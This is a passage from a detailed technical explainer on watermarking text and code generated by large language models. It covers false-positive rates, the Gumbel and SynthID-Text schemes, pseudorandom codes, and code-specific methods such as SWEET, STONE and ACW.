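| Dao and colleagues | textGrain, several collections | 1% | Near 1% on average, well above it for some keys |
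| Dao and colleagues | SynthID, Python code | 1% | Above 1% for every key |

The textGrain result shows a mathematical weakness that the green list shares. The binomial formula gives the average false-positive rate over many random keys, but a provider normally picks one key and uses it for everything. In an example from Dao and colleagues, nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average rate is 1%, but a provider that picked the tenth key would have a rate of 10%. Dao and colleagues found this failure in virtually all the schemes whose guarantee is an average over keys, a group that includes the green list.

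For example, every file in a codebase might open with the same license notice, and an unusually large share of that notice might be green under the provider's key. The notice would then raise every file's score, so the false alarms would occur together. Counting repeats once within each file does not help, because the notice occurs only once in each. Another key might lower all the scores instead, and the average over keys would look fine.

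*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) deals with this by trying many keys on unmarked text and keeping one whose scores match the formula's predictions. Dao and colleagues prefer a stricter threshold, which they can justify for any kind of text. For a 1% target, they could flag only results that chance would produce once in 40,000 texts, averaged over all keys. At most one key in 200 could then have a false-positive rate above 1 in 200, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 1 in 40,000. The 0.5% risk of a bad key and the 0.5% risk of a false alarm under a good one add up to the 1% target. The file with 78 green tokens would still count as marked, because its exact probability is about 9 in a million, below the threshold of 25 in a million. For most watermarks, Dao and colleagues found that the stricter threshold missed only slightly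 more marked text.

This repair does not work for the SynthID detector that Dao and colleagues tested, which has no formula for its scores in unmarked text. Its builder instead scores a sample of unmarked text and sets the threshold so that 1% of the sample exceeds it. This accounts for the use of a single key, but it works only if later texts resemble the sample. Python code did not resemble it, and the detector exceeded its advertised false-positive rate under all 1,000 keys. They report that actual rates can exceed 40%, and illustrate the worst failures with SynthID on Python code and an image watermark on screenshots of web pages.

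They had to infer which version of the detector Google uses, because the details are not public, so these figures do not measure the detector for Claude's watermark. Anthropic's August 2026 explanation of that watermark gives no false-positive rate. A company that wants to use such a detector on its codebase should first run it on many of its own files from before the watermark existed. Any files it flags are false alarms, and their share of the total is the false-positive rate for that company's code.

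### Why a negative result proves little

A low score can mean the text has no mark or the mark is too weak to detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of their marked 200-token news passages at a threshold of 4, with half the vocabulary green and δ at 2. The misses were mostly low-entropy passages, such as templates and memorized text. In one, the model continued a sports interview with the same words whether the watermark was on or off, and the marked version scored −1.13, below the average for unmarked text.

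Watermarking often leaves generated code unchanged. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested the public version of SynthID on two open models, giving each the same random seed with and without the watermark. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical in both runs, so no detector could find a mark in them. Most of the other samples were short, and detection on code was barely better than chance.

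These differences determine how much an auditor learns from a negative result. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% chance that a text carries a particular provider's mark. For a news passage like those in the 2023 experiment, a negative result lowers that chance to about 1.6%, if nobody has edited the text. For a short function, if the detector finds only 5% of marked functions and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, a negative result lowers the chance only to 49%. Some short functions may also carry no mark at all, since the EU's code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University.

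## Marking text without changing word probabilities

A watermark can leave the model's word probabilities unchanged. The software already uses a random number to pick each token, and it can compute that number from the key. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same way, but someone with a record of the moves could later work out that they match pi.

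In November 2022, during a year at OpenAI, Aaronson described such a scheme in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer there, had built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough to recognize the model's text.

### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson gave the full rule a few months later on the podcast AXRP (2023). For every token the model might write next, the software feeds the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate token into a function that returns a number r between 0 and 1. This number looks random to anyone without the key. If the model gives the candidate a probability of p, the software computes r^(1/p). It then writes the candidate with the largest result.

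| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.000006 |

Here the software writes B. The exponent 1/p holds back unlikely tokens: C would have needed an r above 0.928 to beat B.

The exponent also preserves each token's probability exactly. A token with probability p gets a result of at most x when r is at most x^p. This happens with probability x^p, because r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the density at x is p·x^(p−1). For the token to win with result x, all the others must have lower results. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance of this is x^(1−p). Multiplying the two gives p·x^(p−1)·x^(1−p) = p for every x, and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives the token's chance of winning, which is also p. Token B therefore wins in 30% of cases, as it would have without the watermark. Fu (2024),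 in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, points out that the rule is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, an older way of sampling from a list of probabilities. Many papers call the scheme the Gumbel watermark.

The detector can't compute p, because it has neither the prompt nor the model. But it can recompute r for each token in the text, and tokens with a high r were more likely to be chosen. It gives each token a score of ln(1/(1 − r)), which rises steeply as r approaches 1, and adds up the scores. B's score is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

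In unmarked text, the scores have an average and standard deviation of 1. In marked text, the average score at a position where n words are equally likely is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 1.5 for two words and about 2.08 for four. If only one word is possible, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text. A marked passage with two equally likely words at each of 100 positions would have a total score of about 150. An unmarked passage of that length would reach that total about 6 times in a million.

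Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed for detection grows as log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer and δ is the average entropy per token. Reducing the chance of error from 1% to one in a million therefore takes only three times as much text. More predictable text has to be much longer, since halving the entropy quadruples the number of tokens needed.

The score can be improved somewhat. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proposed another test for the same watermark and proved it near-optimal among watermarking schemes that don't rely on knowledge of the model. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities at each position are independent draws from one source, a simplification for real writing.

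### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which marks Gemini's responses, uses a knockout tournament instead of a formula. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out these steps for each token:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to get a seed.
2. From the seed, it computes a 0 or a 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a separate value for each round of the tournament.
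3. It draws candidates using the model's own probabilities: two candidates for a tournament of one round, four for two rounds, and 2^m for m rounds. The same token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. The one with the higher value for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. It pairs the winners again, using the next round's values, until one token remains. It writes that token.

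Suppose the software runs a two-round tournament to choose the word after "The weather today is cold and", and it draws "gray", "overcast", "gray" and "gloomy". The first-round values are 0 for "gray" and 1 for both "overcast" and "gloomy", so each "gray" loses its match. The second-round values are 0 for "overcast" and 1 for "gloomy", so the software writes "gloomy". Someone with the key can later recompute the two values for "gloomy" and find that both are 1.

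Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates per token. The software can avoid drawing them by calculating how each round changes the odds. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula:

p′ = p(1 + g − s)

Here p is a token's probability before the round, g is its value, and s is the total probability of all the tokens whose value is 1. For the same key and the weather probabilities from earlier, with values of 0 in both rounds for "cloudy", the odds change like this:

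| Word | Values | Original probability | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 0, 1 | 50% | 27.5% | 41.0% |
| overcast | 1, 0 | 30% | 46.5% | 22.9% |
| gloomy | 1, 1 | 15% | 23.3% | 34.7% |
| cloudy | 0, 0 | 5% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The method leaves probabilities unchanged on average over all possible seeds, even though "gloomy" is more than twice as likely as before in this example. The value g is 1 half the time, and s also averages one half, so 1 + g − s averages exactly 1. Each round uses new, independent values, so the same is true of every later round. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) relies on this result for its own watermark, which uses the same two-candidate tournament.

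The result depends on having exactly two candidates in each match. Suppose a common word has a probability of 90% and a rare one has 10%. With two candidates, the rare word wins 19% of the time when only its own value is 1, 1% when only the other word's value is 1, and 10% when the values are equal. These cases occur a quarter, a quarter and half of the time, so the rare word's average is 10%, the same as its original probability. With three candidates, the first two figures become 27.1% and 0.1%, which raises its average to 11.8%.

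Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a distorting variant, for providers willing to give up some quality for a stronger signal. In their tests it gave a better balance of detection and fluency than the green list. Gemini uses the non-distorting variant. In a trial on about 20 million responses, Google found no significant difference in users' ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

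### How much evidence each round adds

The detector's simplest score is the average of the values for all the tokens in the text. In unmarked text the values behave like fair coin tosses, so they average about 0.5. A text of 200 tokens with 30 rounds per token gives 6,000 values, and an average of 0.526 would be four standard deviations above 0.5.

A short calculation gives the average to expect from marked text after one round. The software draws two candidates. With probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens, both candidates are the same token. The match then makes no difference, and the winner's value is still a coin toss that averages ½. Otherwise the candidates are different tokens, and the winner's value is 1 unless both have a 0, so it averages ¾. Together these give:

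½ × Σp² + ¾ × (1 − Σp²) = ½ + ¼(1 − Σp²)

For the weather example, Σp² is 0.365 and the expected value is about 0.659. After "2 + 2 =", where "4" has a probability of 99.9%, the expected value is 0.5005. The signal shrinks toward zero as one token's probability approaches 100%. With a single round, it would take about 160 tokens as unpredictable as the weather choice to get an average score four standard deviations above chance, or about 16 million tokens as predictable as the "4".

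Further rounds provide more values per token, but each one reduces the remaining uncertainty about which token will be chosen. In the weather example, the expected excess over ½ is 0.159 in the first round and about 0.147 in the second, on average over seeds. After many rounds, one token usually has almost all the probability, so later rounds have little effect. One of the scores that Dathathri and colleagues propose therefore gives more weight to early rounds. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), this weighted score performed about as well as the plain average, especially at high temperatures. Its distribution in unmarked text has no simple formula.

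In most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used a third kind of score, produced by a detector trained on marked and unmarked text to weight each value. This detector finds more marked texts than the simple average does. Sander and colleagues used a standard z-score instead when they compared SynthID-Text with their own watermark, because the detector's weights depend on the training examples and a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

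Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with Aaronson's rule on open models answering everyday questions. At the same text length, SynthID-Text with the learned detector outperformed Aaronson's rule. The advantage was largest at low temperatures, where the models' choices were more predictable, and small at high ones. So the tournament seems to help most when the model's word choices leave little room for a watermark, though it can't create more room.

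Researchers have since looked for better ways to use the same entropy. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the signal per layer must fall in every existing distortion-free scheme that stacks layers in this way. It recommends making each layer weaker, so that the first ones leave more entropy for the rest, and reports that this improves detection and helps the watermark survive edits. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes LUNA, which varies the number of rounds according to how unpredictable the next word is likely to be. LUNA estimates this from the parts of speech of the preceding words, so the detector can repeat the estimate from the text alone. Using the model's actual entropy would mean running the model again for every text tested. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that MCmark, a scheme without the tournament,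 improved detection by more than 10% over earlier distortion-free watermarks.

### When the same context comes up again

The argument that probabilities stay the same assumes a fresh random number at every position. But the same key and preceding tokens always give the same numbers, which can make the output visibly repetitive. Suppose a user asks a model marked with Aaronson's rule for a long series of coin flips, each of them one token with even odds. The last four flips can form only 16 combinations, and each combination always leads to the same next flip. By the twentieth flip at the latest, some combination has come up twice, and the series repeats itself from then on.

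Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) similarly objects that both Aaronson's scheme and the green list systematically bias a model's output, and mentions prompts for which the bias is easy to see. Its own method takes the random numbers from a long keyed list, one for each position in the response, so none is reused until the list runs out, and the provider can make the list longer than any response. But *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* points out that if every response starts from the same seed, the same words become more likely to open every response. The provider could keep many seeds and pick one at random each time, but the detector would then have to try them all.

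SynthID-Text turns its watermark off when a context repeats. The software stores every group of four tokens that it has used as a context, and if one comes up again, it draws the next token without the watermark. In a file where ten functions have the same comment above them, the first copy of the comment would be watermarked, but most of the tokens in the other nine would not. A detector that counts each repeated context only once will skip most of the same positions.

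The guarantee a provider can give depends on how long the software stores contexts. Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several guarantees that other papers had all called distortion-free. The weakest covers a single token, whose probability is unchanged on average over seeds. A stronger one covers a whole response, so that any given text is as likely as it would be without the mark. This requires storing contexts until the response ends. The strongest covers a series of responses and requires storing contexts from one response to the next, which takes more computation and leaves fewer places for the mark.

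Most of Dathathri and colleagues' experiments used the guarantee for a single response, which allows variety to fall across responses. If a hundred people ask for a sentence about the weather and the model begins with the same four words each time, the same values apply to the next word in every response. In the two-round example, about 35 people would read "gloomy" instead of the usual 15. Another word would become more common under a different key, but users only see text marked with the provider's key. Under Aaronson's rule, all hundred people would get the same word if the model's probabilities were the same each time. Aaronson suggests mixing keyed draws with ordinary ones to restore some variety, but this weakens the mark. Dathathri and colleagues found that the tournament lost less variety for the same level of detection.

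### Claude's version

Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as "a version of the SynthID-Text approach" and places it in the family that began with Aaronson's proposal. It says the watermark won't always favor "overcast" or "grey", because the preference changes with the preceding words. This matches the non-distorting variant, but Anthropic does not name the variant in its explanation. *Watermarks Without Verification* notes that nobody outside the company can inspect the settings, including the watermark's strength and whether it turns off below some entropy threshold.

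Anthropic writes that the "nudge" would not apply after "2 + 2 =". This could refer to a switch of that kind, but the tournament behaves almost the same way without one, because when nearly every candidate is "4", nearly every match is between two copies of it. A wrong answer can still win occasionally, but with two candidates per match it does so no more often on average than it would without a watermark.

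The software also has to be fast enough for a commercial service. Many providers use speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues describe two ways to combine this with a watermark. One keeps the full signal but may slow the model down, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken the signal. Without speculative sampling, a 30-round tournament added 0.57% to the time per token for Gemma 7B, an open Google model. Anthropic calls the effect on Claude's speed negligible but doesn't say which method it uses.

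### Marks that no test can find without the key

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a stricter standard than unchanged averages, called undetectability. A tester questions either the marked model or the original, choosing each prompt based on the earlier answers, and then guesses which model it was. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester can do noticeably better than chance. The paper's watermark meets this standard if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

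A tester can quickly detect Aaronson's rule by sending the same request for one coin flip twenty times. The original model would give twenty identical answers about once in 520,000 attempts, while the marked model always does. SynthID-Text with the single-response guarantee would take more prompts to detect, but the tester could eventually notice that "gloomy" turned up too often. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* formally states that every undetectable watermark is distortion-free, but a distortion-free one can be detectable.

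Steganography has to be undetectable, but it is less clear that a watermark does, since a provider can announce its mark openly. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* argues for undetectability as a way to protect quality. A provider can't test every use of its model, and a watermark might pass the usual benchmarks and still harm some unusual task. If no efficient test can tell the watermarked model from the original, then no efficient measure of quality can either, including measures nobody has thought of yet. This is a strong reason to want undetectability if it has few drawbacks.

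In early schemes, a mark that was hard to detect without the key was also easy to break. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* illustrates the problem with a string of bits. The software picks the first ℓ bits at random and computes every later bit from the key and the ℓ bits before it. If ℓ is 20, the same run of 20 bits will probably recur after about a thousand strings, and the repetition reveals the mark. If ℓ is 128, this takes about 2⁶⁴ strings. But each changed bit also spoils the calculation for the next 128 bits, so the detector fails if much more than one bit in 128 has changed. Most schemes that hash the preceding tokens have the same problem.

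### Pseudorandom codes

Pseudorandom error-correcting codes are one way to resolve this conflict. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can repair errors, such as those caused by scratches on a CD. The redundancy makes the encoded message look far from random. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can detect the structure, and any number of encoded strings look like random bits to everyone else.

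The software makes a fresh encoded string for every response and uses its bits in place of random bits. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model writes in bits and that the next bit should be a 1 with 70% probability. If the code bit is a 1, the software writes a 1. If the code bit is a 0, the software writes a 1 with 40% probability. Code bits look like coin tosses, so the overall probability of a 1 is still 70%, and the bit in the text matches the code bit 80% of the time. The detector can therefore treat the text as a damaged copy of the encoded string, and any edits as further damage.

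The hidden structure consists of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions, for example 4, 19 and 57, whose bits always add up to an even number in the encoded string. The detector has a list of these sets and counts how many checks hold. In unmarked text, about half of them hold by chance. If each bit has an 80% probability of matching the encoded string, a check on three positions holds with a probability of ½ + ½ × 0.6³, or about 61%. Out of 500 checks, about 304 would then hold instead of 250. Fewer than one in a million unmarked texts would reach that count.

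Checks on three positions would be too easy to find, though. A string of 1,000 bits has only about 166 million sets of three positions, and a computer could try them all on a collection of marked texts. With ten positions there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, but each check then holds only 50.3% of the time. The detector would need more than 400,000 checks to reach four standard deviations, far more than 1,000 bits allow. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* resolves this by making the number of positions in each check proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. The encoder also flips some bits at random to make the structure harder to find.

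The resulting watermark was the first undetectable one to survive a fixed rate of errors. In a long enough text with enough entropy, the detector still works if random errors change any share of the bits below one half. If the text also has little repetition, the detector can tolerate random deletions too. Editors don't make their changes at random, so the theorem covers only some of the changes made to text in practice.

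The secrecy rests on unproved assumptions. The main one, called learning parity with noise, is that nobody can efficiently distinguish pure noise from slightly corrupted strings drawn from a random code of this type. Some versions also rely on a second assumption about finding hidden parity checks. A reviewer pointed out that this second assumption was false for the settings in the paper's first version. Its authors had to choose new settings, but the results still held.

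Any other robust and undetectable watermark would probably need something similar, since *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that, in a formal sense, building one also means building a pseudorandom code. The same paper reports that researchers have tried the approach on an image generator, which offers much more randomness than a short text. Low entropy is still a problem for text. Where the model is 99% sure of the next bit, the text matches the code only 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Error correction can help a watermark survive such stretches if enough of the surrounding text is less predictable. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, use it this way in a watermark that anyone can check.

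### Fitting a message into the text

All of these methods can also carry a message. One way is to reverse the preference. To write a 0, the software runs the tournament as usual, and to write a 1, it lets the candidate with the lower value win. Reversing a fair coin toss leaves it fair, so the probabilities stay the same on average. With Aaronson's rule, the software can use 1 − r in place of r. *MirrorMark* (2026) uses this kind of reversal to add messages to both schemes. The key can also assign each position in the text to one bit of the message, so that the detector can count the right tokens for each bit.

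Reading a message from a watermark takes much more text than detecting the watermark. Suppose, generously, that every token in a one-round tournament is as open as the word about the weather. Each token then indicates the right bit 66% of the time, and, as calculated above, about 160 tokens would be enough to detect a mark. If the software instead spreads a 32-bit message over 200 tokens, each bit gets about six tokens, and a majority vote misreads each bit 22% of the time. The chance of reading all 32 bits correctly is about 1 in 3,000. Raising it to 99% would take about 110 tokens per bit, or about 3,500 in all.

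More rounds and better codes reduce these figures, but a longer message still needs more text. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* shows how to keep the amount of text roughly proportional to the message's length while the mark stays undetectable.

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* tries to avoid splitting the text by having every token carry evidence about every bit. In tests of a version built on SynthID-Text, with messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits, detection was best with about 100 rounds. Dathathri and colleagues generally used fewer than a third as many for a mark with no message.

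## Marking source code without breaking it

Source code often leaves too few choices open to carry even a yes-or-no watermark, let alone a message. A program has to follow the grammar of its language, match names used elsewhere in the codebase and produce the right result. The model is therefore nearly certain of many tokens, and a wrong one can stop the program from running.

### Forced and free tokens in one function

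This short Python function merges duplicate customer records by keeping the latest one for each email address:

```python
def merge_duplicates(records):
    # Keep the most recent record for each customer
    newest = {}
    for record in records:
        email = record["email"]
        if email not in newest or record["updated"] > newest[email]["updated"]:
            newest[email] = record
    return list(newest.values())
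```

| Part of the function | How free the choice is |
|---|---|
| Colons, brackets and indentation | Forced by Python's grammar |
| `"email"` and `"updated"` | Forced by the company's existing data |
| `newest`, the first time | Free: `latest` or `merged` would do as well |
| `newest`, the other four times | Forced by the first choice |
| The comment | Free, within ordinary English |
| The two sides of `>` | Free: the test also works with the sides swapped and `<` between them |
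| The two conditions around `or` | Forced to stay in this order |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Python checks the conditions from left to right and stops as soon as one is true. If a marking tool swapped them, the function would look up an email address that it had not stored yet and crash on the first record.

### How much code the mark needs

The one-round tournament formula, ½ + ¼(1 − Σp²), shows how much these differences matter. If all T tokens are equally open, dividing the expected excess over ½ by the standard deviation gives:

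z = √T × (1 − Σp²) / 2

Reaching a z-score of 4 takes 256 tokens when each position has two equally likely options (Σp² = 0.5), but about 163,000 when the options are split 99:1 (Σp² = 0.9802). These figures are for a single round. Real schemes combine rounds and need less text, but a nearly forced token still adds almost no evidence of the watermark.

Most functions mix even choices with forced tokens. Suppose a 60-token function has 15 even choices and 45 forced tokens. A detector would need about 17 such functions to reach a score of 4 if it could skip the forced tokens, but about 68 if it counted every token, because forced tokens add noise without adding signal. Much of the research on code watermarks is about finding the tokens that aren't forced, both when marking and when testing.

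### Marking only the open choices

In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) proposed an early solution called SWEET, which adds one test to the green-list method. Before each token is chosen, the software computes the entropy of the model's probabilities. If the entropy is above a threshold, it favors green tokens as usual. Otherwise, it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The detector repeats the test and counts only the tokens that pass.

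A 56-token function might have 16 open tokens and 40 forced ones, with a quarter of the vocabulary green. If 12 of the open tokens are green, and 10 of the forced ones are green by chance, z is 2.47 when all 56 tokens are counted and 4.62 when only the open ones are. But too high a threshold can weaken detection. For a given average signal per token, z grows with the square root of the number of tokens counted, so discarding three-quarters of them helps only if the average signal more than doubles. In the experiments, raising the threshold first improved detection and then reduced it, while the marked programs became steadily more reliable.

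Lee and colleagues tested the method on StarCoder, an open model for code, using standard sets of programming problems. The pass rate is the share of generated programs that pass the tests supplied with each problem. The table shows the best detection they found while allowing the pass rate to fall by roughly a tenth and flagging fewer than 5% of human-written solutions.

| Problems | Pass rate, unmarked | Green list: pass rate | Green list: detected | SWEET: pass rate | SWEET: detected |
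|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40% | 32.6% | 84% |
| MBPP, Python | 37.8% | 34.5% | 18% | 33.8% | 59% |
| DS-1000, Python | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15% | 23.7% | 38% |
| HumanEvalPack, C++ | 29.4% | 25.9% | 60% | 26.2% | 82% |
| HumanEvalPack, Java | 31.5% | 25.5% | 52% | 27.6% | 46% |

SWEET did better than the green list almost everywhere, but these figures are favorable. For the Python problems, the table shows the best results from up to 60 combinations of settings, whereas a provider has to choose its settings before it knows what people will ask for. A false-positive rate of 5% would also be far too high for a company that tests thousands of files.

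Watermarks are easier to detect in longer code. On ClassEval, where the model writes whole Python classes and a typical solution has 352 tokens, SWEET detected 92% of marked programs and the ordinary green list detected 84%. Human solutions to the three sets of Python problems in the table average 57 tokens.

The same experiments included a distortion-free watermark, the Stanford method that takes its random numbers from a long keyed list. It left the HumanEval pass rate essentially unchanged, at 33.6%, but the detector found only 8.5% of marked programs, not much more than the 5% it could flag by accident. One reason is that Lee and colleagues ran StarCoder at a temperature of 0.2, which turns a 60:40 choice into about 88:12 and so leaves little randomness to carry the mark. At a temperature of 1, detection rose to 43%, but only 19.3% of programs passed. The unmarked model passed 18.3% at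 the same temperature, so the watermark did not cause that fall.

SWEET's detector also needs the model as well as the key, because it has to run the model on the code to recompute the entropy. It should preferably use the original prompt too, which an auditor rarely has. Lee and colleagues tried five generic prompts instead, such as the opening of an unnamed solution function, and averaged the scores. Detection got worse but still beat the green list. In another test, detection got only slightly worse when they used a 7-billion-parameter model in place of the 13-billion-parameter one that had written the code. Both models were trained on the same data, so an unrelated model might not work as well.

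### Leaving the syntax alone

Changing a high-entropy token can still harm the code. Kim, Park and Han (2025), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, measured entropy by type of token in Python code and found that keywords had the highest average. A model may assign similar probabilities to `for`, `if` and `return` because the program could be built in several ways. If the watermark pushes the model toward a less suitable keyword, the change can introduce a logic error.

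They also counted the tokens that SWEET marked on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Syntax made up 12.6% of them, but most of that was delimiters (such as brackets and commas) or whitespace. Keywords were less than a tenth of the syntax tokens, or about 1% of everything marked. Lee and colleagues, working with StarCoder, had found a much larger share of keywords above their thresholds, between 12% and 20%. How much a watermark disturbs keywords therefore seems to depend on the model and on how researchers classify tokens.

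The alternative from Kim and colleagues, called STONE, ignores entropy and goes by token type:

1. The software draws a candidate token from the model's ordinary probabilities.
2. If the candidate is a keyword, whitespace, a type name, a delimiter or an operator, the software leaves the probabilities unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it raises the scores of green tokens.
4. It then draws the final token.

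The detector counts green tokens only among non-syntax tokens, such as names, comments and text strings. It needs the key, the tokenizer and a list of syntax tokens, but not the model. On HumanEval+, detection took 4.6 seconds in total, compared with 34.7 for SWEET.

STONE does not fully protect syntax, because the software draws again after checking the candidate token. If the candidate is a name, the software raises the probability of every green token, including green brackets and keywords, and one of those may be drawn instead. Even so, STONE had little effect on pass rates. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, another open model, the pass rate on MBPP+ was 57.1% with and without STONE, while SWEET lowered it to 50.2%. On HumanEval+ it fell from 59.5% to 58.7% with STONE and to 57.4% with SWEET. STONE also had the highest pass rates of the watermarks tested in C++ and Java, at 62.2% and 44.5%.

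Kim and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the chance that a marked program gets a higher score than a human-written one. Random guessing would give 0.5. STONE reached 0.982 on MBPP+, but 0.777 on HumanEval+, 0.729 on C++ and 0.721 on Java. These averages do not show how many marked programs a detector would find if it were set to rarely flag human-written code.

Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) measured that directly in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, using a smaller Qwen model to generate 820 pairs of marked and unmarked programs for the HumanEval+ problems. The AUROC was 0.869, but the detector found only 42.8% of marked programs at a 1% false-positive rate and 60.4% at 5%. They used a push of δ = 2, four times as large as in the original HumanEval+ experiment.

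For the retest, Choi and colleagues removed the syntax check during generation because it did not match the detector's, so their version could raise the probability of any token. They also corrected a setting in the released software that had kept the green list the same at every position. If the original experiments ran with that fault, their scores are hard to interpret. Either way, the high score on MBPP+ is surprising because its solutions average only 40 tokens.

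Other schemes use the grammar more actively. *CodeIP* (2024) trains a separate predictor to guess the type of the next token, such as a keyword or a punctuation mark, and uses those guesses to steer the choice of tokens while it embeds a message. When Kim and colleagues reproduced it, detection was excellent, with an AUROC of at least 0.945, but only 1.8% of the HumanEval+ programs passed their tests and none of the C++ ones did. Kim and colleagues developed a competing method, so better settings for *CodeIP* may exist, but their result still illustrates that a grammatical program can be wrong. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) uses the grammar to find which tokens are valid at each position, then varies the strength of the push according to the token's role in the program instead of strictly dividing token types into marked and unmarked.

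### Comments and names as carriers

Methods that avoid syntax put much of the mark in comments and names. Comments are safe to change but short. The one in the merge function has eight words. Even if each word were a choice between two equally likely options, 32 such comments would be needed to supply the 256 tokens in the one-round example.

A model has many options when it first names something in code, but it must then reuse the name it chose. In the merge function, the first `newest` can carry evidence of the watermark, but the four later ones only repeat it. Lee and colleagues found that names made up 26% of the tokens above their lowest entropy threshold and 63% above their highest, so the watermark depends more on names as a scheme becomes more selective.

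*PromptMark* (2026) puts its mark in the same places without changing the model's probabilities. It guides the model through the prompt and reads the mark from the first letters of names and comments. For example, calling a variable `latest` instead of `newest` changes the first letter from "n" to "l". The method works with models that users can reach only through a public service.

However, programmers can change names and delete comments without affecting how the program runs. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that deleting comments alone sharply reduced detection on HumanEval for both SWEET and EWD, a method that marks every token but gives high-entropy ones more weight in the score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how STONE worked could also rename every variable.

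*MCGMark* (2024), a watermark meant for tracing malicious code, takes the opposite approach and skips whatever is easy to change. After a word such as `def`, `for` or `if`, it marks nothing more on that line. It also skips text inside brackets and quotation marks, and everything after an equals sign or a comment symbol. These rules would leave almost nothing to mark in the merge function. A scheme that avoids the code people freely edit therefore needs much longer programs to hold its mark.

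### Rewriting finished code

A tool can also add the mark after the model has finished, by rewriting the code without changing what it does. This method depends on how many equivalent ways there are to write the program, not on how certain the model was of each token.

ACW, from Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Universal Watermarking for LLM-Generated Code Detection*, has 46 such transformations. One removes an `else` that follows a `return`, since the program would reach the next lines only if it had not already returned. Another turns a loop into a list comprehension, Python's compact way of building a list. (A scheme by Guo and Cheng (2025), in *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models*, has the same abbreviation but learns how to influence the choice of tokens.)

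To mark a program, ACW finds the transformations that apply to it, sorts them into a secret order and applies the first several. Each is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The detector can therefore try the same transformations again and report a watermark if none of them changes the program.

Some unmarked programs will pass this test because their programmers already write that way. If each of six transformations had an independent, even chance of matching by accident, about 1.6% of unmarked programs would match all six. But a programmer's habits are correlated, so someone who writes compact code or uses a refactoring tool may satisfy many of the rules at once. On Python code from several models, Li and colleagues report detection rates above 94% with false positives below 1%, and say the transformations don't change what the code does.

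*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses transformations and variable names as two separate channels. The software can change a name by adding a capital letter, a trailing underscore or a suffix. It represents each possible edit as 1 if it makes the edit and 0 if it does not, then looks for a set of edits that passes secret parity checks. Many sets pass, and the software picks one at random, so the same message does not always leave the same pattern.

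Nie and colleagues' method averaged 99.20% detection accuracy on Python code from GPT-4 and StarCoder, and the code lost between 0% and 0.14% of its functionality. For the StarCoder programs, SWEET's detection rate was about 62 percentage points lower on average. Nie and colleagues could mark about six times as many programs as ACW could on APPS, a set of programming problems, and twice as many on HumanEval and MBPP. However, they left out programs of fewer than five lines. Their detector normally reports a watermark if either channel matches, which helps when one is damaged but causes more false positives than requiring both to match.

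### Fitting 24 bits into a file

Choi and colleagues use similar edits to store a four-character model name such as "gpt4", with six bits for each character. A variable name carries two bits through its style:

| Style | Bits |
|---|---|
| `num_val` | 00 |
| `numVal` | 01 |
| `NumVal` | 10 |
| `NUM_VAL` | 11 |

The tool uses eight pairs of equivalent expressions, and each occurrence of an expression from a pair carries one bit. In a function that checks for prime numbers, the tool renames `num_val` to `NumVal`, changes `num_val <= 1` to `1 >= NumVal`, and changes `num_val % i == 0` to `0 == NumVal % i`.

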